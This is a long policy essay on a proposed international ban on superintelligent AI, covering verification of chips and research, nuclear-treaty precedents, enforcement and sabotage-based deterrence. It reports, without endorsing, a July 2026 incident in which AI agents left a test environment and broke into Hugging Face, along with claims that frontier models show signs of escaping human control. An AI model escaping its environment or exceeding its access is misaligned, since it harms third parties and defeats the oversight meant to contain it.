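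Chips get past export controls partly because officials lose track of them once a company has sold them. Ansari notes that the rules depend on someone being able to verify who is using a chip, notice when a dealer in a third country resells it, and stop a banned customer from renting the same computing power online. The controls don't provide these abilities. A treaty would do better if it tracked chips throughout their lives and the receiving country helped. Until then, customs records can at least reveal suspicious trade routes, and Ansari considers this analysis usable now.

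Nuclear suppliers agreed in the 1970s to restrict exports of sensitive equipment, yet the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The closest successful precedent for monitoring chip production is the INF Treaty, under which inspectors monitored the gates of missile factories. AI chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors would also need to track them inside the factory.

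### Finding hidden chips

Outsiders know much more about who owns the world's AI chips than about where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to specific companies. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch has traced only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total, to specific buildings.

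Governments could find more than the 15%, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources, such as building permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but perhaps a million of the 4.5 million chips. Most of the rest probably belong to ordinary businesses that never announced a purchase. But if a secret project had 1% of that million, and the chips were as fast as H100s, it could reach MIRI's limit in little more than a day.

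Satellites can reliably find large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and has conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was tiny, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. But Scher and colleagues independently give a similar figure, and say it is doubtful whether sites with 1,000 chips could be found. Intelligence agencies may well do better than this program.

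The table compares a cluster's capabilities with the chance of spotting it if nobody has tried to hide it. The training times come from MIRI and assume efficient use of the chips.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's deadline for registering it | Chance of spotting it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Fairly high |
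| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Doubtful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Low |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Very low |

MIRI's deadlines follow the training times closely, so inspectors would reach each size of cluster at about the time it could cross the limit. This schedule makes sense for clusters whose owners cooperate, but the table shows that an uncooperative owner with 1,000 chips could break the treaty in less than two weeks. Satellites would probably not detect a cluster of that size.

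Deliberate concealment makes a ban harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Why this task fails first

Monitoring known chips still works as dangerous training runs get smaller, because inspectors watch each chip individually, but it gets more expensive. Tracking new chips also still works, because every chip has to come out of a factory. Hidden chips become harder to find, because a smaller project uses less power, employs fewer people and fits into a more ordinary building, and there are far more of those to search.

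By one estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could visit all of them, since the IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than a tenth of a megawatt, enough for about 100 H100 chips. Electricity records don't help much in finding data centres of that size, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

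Better training methods would quickly reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. If the compute needed for a dangerous system fell threefold each year, a project that needed 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. At a sixfold rate, it would need only 1,000 after 15 months. The chance of finding secret projects could therefore be good when a treaty starts but poor within four years, unless the restrictions on research slowed this progress.

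If governments track every new chip, a hidden stockpile can't grow, so inspectors only have to find the chips that existed when the treaty began. Those chips will also wear out, and companies usually replace theirs after a few years. But if the treaty banned better chip designs, old chips would stay useful for longer than they do now.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any system of checks can keep AI below a fixed level of ability forever. They think its role is to monitor the most advanced projects, so that societies have time to prepare defences before weaker actors catch up. That is a reasonable aim for dangers such as cyberattacks, but it does little to address MIRI's concern, because MIRI thinks there is no defence against a superintelligence. The methods in the RAND study are also designed for larger projects than MIRI has in mind, with thousands of chips working for several months.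 Even 2,000 H100s working for two months would exceed MIRI's limit about tenfold.

### Tips and surprise inspections

Nuclear inspections were also weakest at finding secret sites, for which inspectors relied mostly on tips from intelligence agencies. An AI treaty would depend on such tips at least as heavily. MIRI's draft would therefore have the United States and China each run its own verification effort, with a central office to receive what other members' intelligence agencies learn.

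A tip is useful only if inspectors can act on it. Under the draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of an order for a challenge inspection. In the meantime, officials from another member state could search vehicles leaving the site. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

However, the order needs the agreement of every member of the treaty's council, which at first would be just the United States and China, so either government could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft treaty should adopt that rule or at least remove the veto for the country under suspicion. Even the better rule doesn't guarantee inspections, since no member of the chemical treaty has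 ever requested a challenge inspection.

### Checking a ban on research

Research is even harder to detect by satellite, so MIRI's draft relies mainly on people to monitor it. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who once worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. They would also track where these researchers work and place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

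Interviews are cheap and governments could start them now, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues say this depends on how well people can lie. Better lie detectors might help, though a police state would also use them for repression. The draft lets a researcher's own government supervise the interview to prevent mistreatment. In 2002 and 2003, many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to UN inspectors without an official present or a tape recorder running, probably because they feared what would happen if their government suspected them of revealing information.

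Whistleblowers may be more useful. MIRI's draft would cancel any contract that forbids them to speak, outlaw retaliation, and offer asylum to them and their families. It would not pay them, because other governments might see payment as bribing citizens to betray their own government.

The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of 200 people had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. For a team of ten, it would be under 10%. These estimates may be too high, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but no senior insider exposed it to the West until 17 years after Moscow had signed the treaty banning it. MIRI is counting on AI researchers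 to speak up sooner, which they might do if they believed that their work could kill their own children.

Inspectors could also look for the results of forbidden research. Developers planning a medium-sized training run would have to show their code and use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. Tests of the finished models would show whether developers were getting more ability from the same compute. Both checks would catch careless researchers, or honest ones who had misread the rules, but could miss a secret project, which would not submit its code.

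Nuclear treaties offer little help with verifying a ban on AI research. Under the Additional Protocol, states report some research that uses no nuclear material, but no treaty tries to verify that physicists have stopped thinking about bomb designs. None has needed to, because a bomb design is useless without nuclear material. In AI, a training method that needs fewer chips makes all the other checks less effective. The research ban would be the hardest part of MIRI's plan to verify, and the search for hidden chips depends on it.

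### Secrets, espionage and cost

Companies will object that inspectors could steal their models. To prevent this, Shavit proposes a small "trusted cluster" of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The developer would load its records there, the inspectors would run their tests, and only a result such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. Companies that didn't want foreigners in their buildings could remove the storage drives and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

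These precautions could work well against ordinary spying by inspectors, if engineers can build the trusted clusters. But MIRI's draft weakens them by giving the United States and China everything the treaty's technical body learns, so a French or Korean company would have to trust two foreign governments with its secrets. A leak could harm the company, and it could also help a government cheat on the treaty by revealing an efficient training method.

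Another fear is that a list of data centres could be used as a list of targets. In the nuclear study, Baker replies that almost all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear power facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. The argument is strong for the largest data centres, which satellites can find anyway, but weaker for small or military ones and for countries that have no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

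Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting AI chips at or below what states already accept for nuclear inspections, if the rules cover only very large projects. Inspections under MIRI's lower limit would cost more. The IAEA spends roughly half a million dollars a year on verification for each inspector, so 4,700 inspectors would cost about $2.5 billion a year. That is about 0.4% of the value of the world's 20 million AI chips, which would be worth some $630 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. Companies whose chips had to stand idle and researchers who had to change careers would bear larger losses.

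Some governments will also object to the most powerful device on Ansari's list, a switch that would let an outside authority disable chips remotely. Since the United States dominates chip design, other countries would suspect that the US government controlled the switch. One proposal is to require several governments to consent before anyone could use it, but nobody has worked out the details. A treaty could do without the switch. The IAEA has no power to shut down reactors, and few states would have accepted its inspectors if they had been given that power.

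## What it would take for states to join

In 1946 the United States proposed an international agency far more powerful than the IAEA has ever been. It would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear plant in the world, including American ones. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Advocates of a treaty against superintelligence have to explain why governments would agree to one now.

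### The Baruch Plan

Baruch started from a report that a State Department committee under Dean Acheson had completed that March. The committee's consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections would not be enough, because nuclear power and nuclear bombs require mostly the same materials and plants. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run the dangerous plants itself and supply governments with fuel that nobody could use in a weapon. (Such fuel turned out to be impossible to make.) The Authority would also have spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance" (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*), so that no country would gain a large advantage if the scheme broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory.

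The report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and proposed that no member of the UN Security Council be able to veto it. Under his plan, a survey of Soviet resources would come first, and the United States would destroy its bombs only once the control system was in place.

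Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, while a committee studied how to check compliance. The veto would stay, and each government would punish its own offenders.

Moscow valued the veto because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe think the quarrel over it was strategically pointless, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, whatever the voting rules. The order of the steps in Baruch's plan mattered more. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that Moscow had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium deposits. The plan required it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. In the meantime the United States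 would keep its nuclear monopoly and could go on making bombs.

In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, the talks then dragged on until November 1949, although the commission had admitted a stalemate in May 1948. The LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* notes that governments created the IAEA only in 1957, with much weaker powers.

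Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was determined to build a bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. In Washington, many officials expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last for years, partly because Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

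### Is AI a better prospect?

Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in this history. International control of nuclear weapons would normally have sounded naive, but it became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima because people feared the new weapon, had just lived through a terrible war and were listening to scientists. The support was shallow, however. Baruch's team wanted international control only if the United States made no substantial concessions, and President Truman had appointed Baruch largely because Congress would accept him.

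Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a problem that negotiation could not have solved. Inspectors with enough access to the Soviet Union to reassure the United States would also have learned where to aim American bombs. They think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as two equally armed superpowers, or leaders who feared an arms race far more than the leaders of the time did.

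The United States and China are closer to equal in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Neither country has a superintelligence, so renouncing it should be easier than destroying a weapon they already relied on.

An agreement on AI would also be harder to reach than one on nuclear weapons because private companies already profit from AI and no event like Hiroshima has shown the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from extra warheads, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

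ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the SALT agreements as grounds for hope, because bitter rivals cooperated on them. But SALT let both countries keep their missiles and watch each other by satellite. A ban on superintelligence would put foreign inspectors in data centres and restrict research, which is much closer to what Baruch proposed.

### The non-proliferation bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed partly because the five recognised nuclear powers didn't have to give anything up immediately. In return for the other members forgoing nuclear weapons, the treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. It now has 191 parties, according to Scher and colleagues.

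The arrangement caused resentment from the start. A country qualifies as a nuclear power under the treaty only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India had not, and it refused to join a treaty it considered discriminatory. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh later called the system "nuclear apartheid". West Germany and Japan complained that inspectors might burden their nuclear industries and learn their commercial secrets while American competitors went uninspected. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to IAEA inspectors as well.

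The unfulfilled promise of disarmament has caused the most lasting anger. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear powers are modernising their weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined it.

Sharing civilian technology also had drawbacks. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 2008 the main exporting countries agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology anyway. This gave a country outside the treaty much of what members had renounced weapons to get.

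### What an AI treaty could offer

Most countries would give up very little by joining, because they have no laboratory capable of building superintelligence, just as most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no realistic prospect of building a bomb. If the danger is real, they already share it but have no say over attempts to build superintelligence in California or Beijing. A treaty that reliably stopped those attempts would benefit them even if nobody paid them to sign.

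Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding members with security and with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Their draft agreement would let only members own large clusters of AI chips or the factories that make the chips, and would allow economic pressure on states that stay out. A government that wanted modern AI in its hospitals and tax offices would therefore have a strong reason to join.

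The draft has a cut-off similar to the 1967 one, however. Companies could keep using models they had trained before the treaty, but nobody could train a new one above 10²⁴ FLOP. An Indian company could not then build a model to match one that an American company was already selling. The rule is fairer than the nuclear one because no government would have the right to build a superintelligence, but it would still preserve the commercial lead of whoever was ahead when the treaty was signed.

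Negotiators could make joining more attractive at little expense, since a model, unlike a reactor, costs almost nothing to copy. They could require the leading companies to license their existing models to every member at a fixed price, or to let members run them in shared data centres. Scher and colleagues mention pooled resources in an early stage of their plan but don't work out the terms. These deserve more attention, because Washington would have to persuade its companies to give up some profits as well as future products.

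A country that received chips could later use them for a banned training run, much as India used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to make plutonium for a nuclear test. Giving members remote access to computers in monitored buildings would be safer than sending them the hardware. That would make poorer countries dependent on whoever hosted the buildings, so the buildings would need to be spread around the world, much as Oppenheimer's group planned for nuclear plants.

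Security guarantees are harder to offer convincingly. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A small country would be wise to trust inspections of the great powers' data centres more than a promise to defend it.

### Who would decide

MIRI's draft gives authority over the treaty to an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council can act only if both agree, and either can veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. The council appoints that body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once. It may also invite other governments to its discussions or admit them as full members.

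The council can also amend the treaty on its own. Other members may recommend changes, which the council must consider but need not adopt, and may attend a review conference every three years. By contrast, an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that ratify it. It is a lot to ask any government, such as France's or India's, to sign a treaty that two other countries could rewrite.

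Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and can change the rules quickly. Vetoes become a serious obstacle as a council grows. If each member blocked one proposal in five, independently of the others, a council of two would pass 64% of proposals, a council of five 33% and a council of seven 21%. But a larger council wouldn't need to give every member a veto.

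The IAEA's board has 35 members and usually decides by majority vote, so it could report Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 even though Russia and China voted against it. An agency on this model would give more countries a voice, but the United States and China would find it harder to protect themselves from an embarrassing finding and might refuse to join for that reason. A reasonable compromise would give the two countries a veto over loosening the limits and let a majority order inspections.

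Others have proposed a single international laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre near Geneva. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a version called MAGIC, which would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

| | MIRI's coalition | Agency like the IAEA | Single laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China, jointly | A broad board, mostly by majority | The governments that fund it |
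| Main task | Stopping dangerous training and research | Checking what members declare | Developing advanced AI for all members |
| Main attraction | The two leading powers keep control | Other countries have a real say | Members share the results |
| Main weakness | Other countries have little say | The leading powers could be outvoted | It might build the thing everyone fears |

A joint laboratory would remove much of the reason to race, because members would share whatever it built. It would not solve the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence, and whoever ran it would have enormous power. Scher and colleagues would leave any such project until much later, and they list a globally monitored one among the possible conditions for lifting the ban.

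### From transparency to a halt

Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready for their full treaty, so they sketch a six-stage path, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. First steps | Joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders; a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets; tracking of chips begins |
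| 2. Disclosure | Secure lines between officials; yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and data centres; advance notice of large training runs |
| 3. Limits | Negotiations on a training ban and research restrictions; trials of chip monitoring |
| 4. Treaty | The full agreement takes effect |
| 5. Research | Countries work on making superintelligence safe and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power |
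| 6. Development | Countries build superintelligence, with the safeguards in place |

Training would continue without limit through the first three stages. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* objected to a similar gap in Baruch's plan, which would have let Americans go on making bombs during most of the transition. Scher and colleagues note that START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in nine years, and the limits would be out of date before anyone signed. The early stages would have to take months rather than years, perhaps with a temporary cap on training during the talks.

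The order of disclosure could also cause trouble. Satellites and company reports already reveal most of the large American data centres, but foreigners are unsure how many chips China has, including smuggled ones. That uncertainty gives Beijing bargaining power, like the cards Wallace described, and Beijing would give it up in the second stage, before the United States had accepted any limit. Zaidi and Dafoe think such trades are especially hard when the two sides disagree about what each concession is worth. It would help if both governments disclosed the same facts on the same day and accepted a small limit with each disclosure.

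### Where governments stand

The United States is the furthest from agreeing. At the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, Aguirre reports. In early November, Trump told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Sanders's bill would instead direct the government to work with other countries against superintelligence, Axios reports. But even a president who wanted a treaty would need the support of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999.

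China's government sounds more willing. MIRI collected official statements in a memo, updated in October 2026, and concluded that China has signalled interest in global AI governance since at least 2017. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

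An essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, though, and China could want AI governed without being willing to halt its development. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. That position would make it awkward for Beijing to sign a treaty that put two countries in charge and stopped all others from developing large models.

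Britain wants to lead international efforts on AI, but it is seeking something milder than a ban. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham said humans must always keep control of AI and warned that it could soon improve itself without human direction. The compact would fall mostly within the first two stages of MIRI's scheme.

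Over 125 British parliamentarians support ControlAI's campaign, according to Sobel's PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. They have recognised superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, though some of them may mean something short of a ban. Sobel concedes that his bill may not lead to an international agreement, but argues that it would make the government face the threat.

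Aguirre reports that in the week of Trump's speech, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These measures would make a treaty easier to check but wouldn't stop anyone from training a larger model.

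### What voters say they want

Polls commissioned by campaigners find majority support for a ban. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and a combined 64% thought either that superhuman AI should never be developed or that it should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. In January 2025 YouGov asked 2,344 British adults on behalf of ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing AI "smarter than human", while 87% favoured making developers prove that their systems were safe before release.

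Poll questions are more informative when they mention a tradeoff. In 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. They preferred the rules by 80% to 9%. But slower development is a small sacrifice compared with restrictions on research or a treaty that Chinese officials help to enforce, and pollsters have rarely asked about those.

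The Chinese government is probably under less public pressure than the US government to slow AI development. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. However, the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and the question wasn't about superintelligence, which people who like current AI products may still fear.

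### What creates political will

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals cooperate when they face a common enemy. Britain and the United States fought Hitler alongside Stalin, and China's Communists and Nationalists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output, far more than MIRI expects a halt to cost. MIRI thinks a coalition could begin with one government fairly convinced of the danger and the other doubtful enough to hesitate.

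Those allies had already been attacked, though, and could see who was attacking them. Their cooperation also ended quickly. Washington and Moscow were arguing over the Baruch Plan a year after Germany surrendered, and China's civil war resumed in 1946. A halt to superintelligence might have to last for decades without an invasion to make the need for it obvious. MIRI concedes that an AI threat is less clear and less external than an invasion, but expects it to become clearer.

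A near miss may be a better model than a war for what would lead states to join. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries came close to nuclear war. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even. The following summer the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed the first nuclear test-ban treaty.

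The two governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, before the crisis, and fallout from earlier tests had already alarmed the public. They disagreed about how to verify a ban on underground tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. The crisis frightened both leaders, but it did not settle this dispute. In July 1963 they left underground tests out and, in less than two weeks, agreed to ban the other kinds, which each country could check from outside the other's territory.

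The closest AI has come to such a scare was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Members of Congress began to consider powers to shut down dangerous AI, and Sobel urged the House of Lords to adopt similar powers for Britain. Sanders cited the attack when he announced his ban. Larsen quotes the open letter in which over 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support "an international effort" to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, the head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue, spoke to the Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei.

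The July break-in killed nobody but drew a lot of attention. So far it has led to bills, letters and speeches, but no binding international limit on AI. The Cuban missile crisis frightened the two men who could start a war, at the same time and for the same reason. The July break-in, by contrast, involved two private companies, and a Chinese official could reasonably have seen it as evidence of poor security at an American laboratory. Two months after the break-in, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," according to the Associated Press.

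Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now and not wait for "another warning shot". He has a point, since a serious enough accident might leave nobody to negotiate. If governments do wait, they may have only a few months to act after the next scare before people lose interest. The test ban was negotiated quickly because diplomats had spent five years working on drafts and knew which parts they could verify. The most useful preparation for an AI treaty is probably to do the same drafting and verification work, and to have the United States and China investigate incidents jointly so that both governments would believe the same account of the next one.

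## Enforcing the ban, leaving it and ending it

Even if the United States and China join, a treaty has to deal with members that cheat, members that leave and states that never join. MIRI's draft handles the three differently at first, but as a last resort it lets members use force against any of them.

| | What the draft provides | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| A member that cheats | Questions, inspection and penalties, then force | Iraq, Iran |
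| A member that leaves | A year's notice and removal of its large chip clusters, then force if it builds anyway | North Korea |
| A state that never joins | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, then force if it builds anyway | India, Pakistan, Israel |

### From a complaint to an attack

Suppose American satellites detect unusual heat from a warehouse in another member state, and the US government suspects it holds several thousand undeclared AI chips. Under the procedure Scher and colleagues drafted, the suspected government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is poor, the treaty's council can order a challenge inspection, and the country has 24 hours to open the building. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors.

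This could take about a week, or little more than a day if the United States skips the questions and the council agrees at once. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the first reply alone. Even so, a cluster of that size could exceed MIRI's training limit within days, so inspectors might arrive after the model is finished or the warehouse has been emptied.

If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Except in emergencies, members should try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they use force.

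The draft calls the use of force "Protective Actions". Any member with credible evidence that someone is building a superintelligence, or is about to, may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre without the council's permission. The member must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

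Letting members act alone gets around the vetoes that the United States and China hold in the council, which could otherwise never act against either country. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, instead has a 15-member council that orders inspections by majority vote. Under this draft, anyone who trains above the limits without permission is also presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence. That presumption would help governments act in time, but it would also make a company that had only miscounted its FLOP look like a threat to all life.

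The promise not to retaliate is the hardest part of the draft to believe. Bombing a data centre in a small country is a realistic threat, but bombing one in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues want the threat mainly to deter leaders who wrongly think a superintelligence would benefit them. Between the two great powers, the more credible threat is probably that each would resume its own research if the other cheated, which would end the treaty.

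### What sanctions have achieved

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and American and European restrictions on oil and banking later added much more pressure. In 2015 Iran agreed to store about two thirds of its centrifuges, ship out most of its enriched uranium and accept closer inspection. In return, other governments lifted most of the sanctions. The agreement was a success, but it took nine years of sanctions to reach.

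The nuclear deal with Iran lasted less than three years. President Trump left it in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran to be complying, and a year later Iran began to exceed its limits. A government that gives something up to escape sanctions has to believe that they will stay lifted, and other governments will remember what happened to Iran.

The Iran nuclear deal let any of its main parties bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. An AI treaty could copy the mechanism, with penalties that take effect unless the council votes to stop them.

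Sanctions on states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a worse record. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan for their 1998 nuclear tests but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

An export cut-off would probably hurt an AI project more than it hurt those two countries, because few factories make AI chips and the chips last only a few years. But a state that already had a stockpile would have years before the cut-off mattered, and a training run can take only days. Under MIRI's draft, non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member countries.

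### What bombing has achieved

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had sold to Iraq. People still argue about whether the attack slowed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb or started it in earnest.

The Wall Street Journal's editors have argued that without the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the United States could never have stood up to Saddam Hussein after he invaded Kuwait. The American Conservative's *Osirak and Iran* quotes and disputes this claim, citing the former CIA analyst Paul Pillar, who thinks the secret programme that followed the raid brought Iraq much closer to a bomb than its earlier work had. According to the University of Southern California's Dornsife college, France had promised to shut the reactor down if it detected any attempt to use it for weapons.

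Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* used new Iraqi sources and found that both sides are partly right. The attack set off a covert weapons programme, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb ten years later. This seems the best-supported account, though nobody can know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. Syria is a better example in favour of bombing, since it is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

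The 2025 campaign against Iran was far larger. Reuters reports that it destroyed or badly damaged the country's enrichment plants, apart from the one at Isfahan that inspectors never reached. But the IAEA can no longer establish how much uranium Iran has or where it is, and its last estimate dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The war that began in February 2026 damaged more nuclear sites but did not resolve the uncertainty about the uranium.

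*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments blame Iranian "stonewalling" for the halt in inspections. The Iranian ambassador quoted in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) blames the attacks. Something similar happened in Iraq. UN inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed suspected weapons sites, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

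Bombing a data centre might delay a project for longer than bombing centrifuges does, because Iran can make its own centrifuges but few countries can make advanced AI chips. This holds only if the treaty's members control the chip factories and the attack comes before the model is finished. After that, a government that expects an attack can copy the model onto a few drives and hide them, and its researchers will still know how they made it.

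### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could hold back superintelligence without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang named this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They argued that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would try to stop it. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing. By their reasoning, every state would expect this, so none would openly try for dominance.

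MAIM's name recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, but the threat is to wreck a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore argues that it matters little whether the victim of the sabotage can prove who did it.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the deterrence plan assumes, so a government might miss the decisive advance or sabotage a project for no reason. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the plan is partly circular, because it relies on threats to make rivals accept inspectors, but a state needs something like inspectors to know when to carry out a threat.

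Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily and that security at most AI companies is very lax. But a plan that relies on lax security is fragile, because companies have good reason to tighten it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists, yet insecure enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects.

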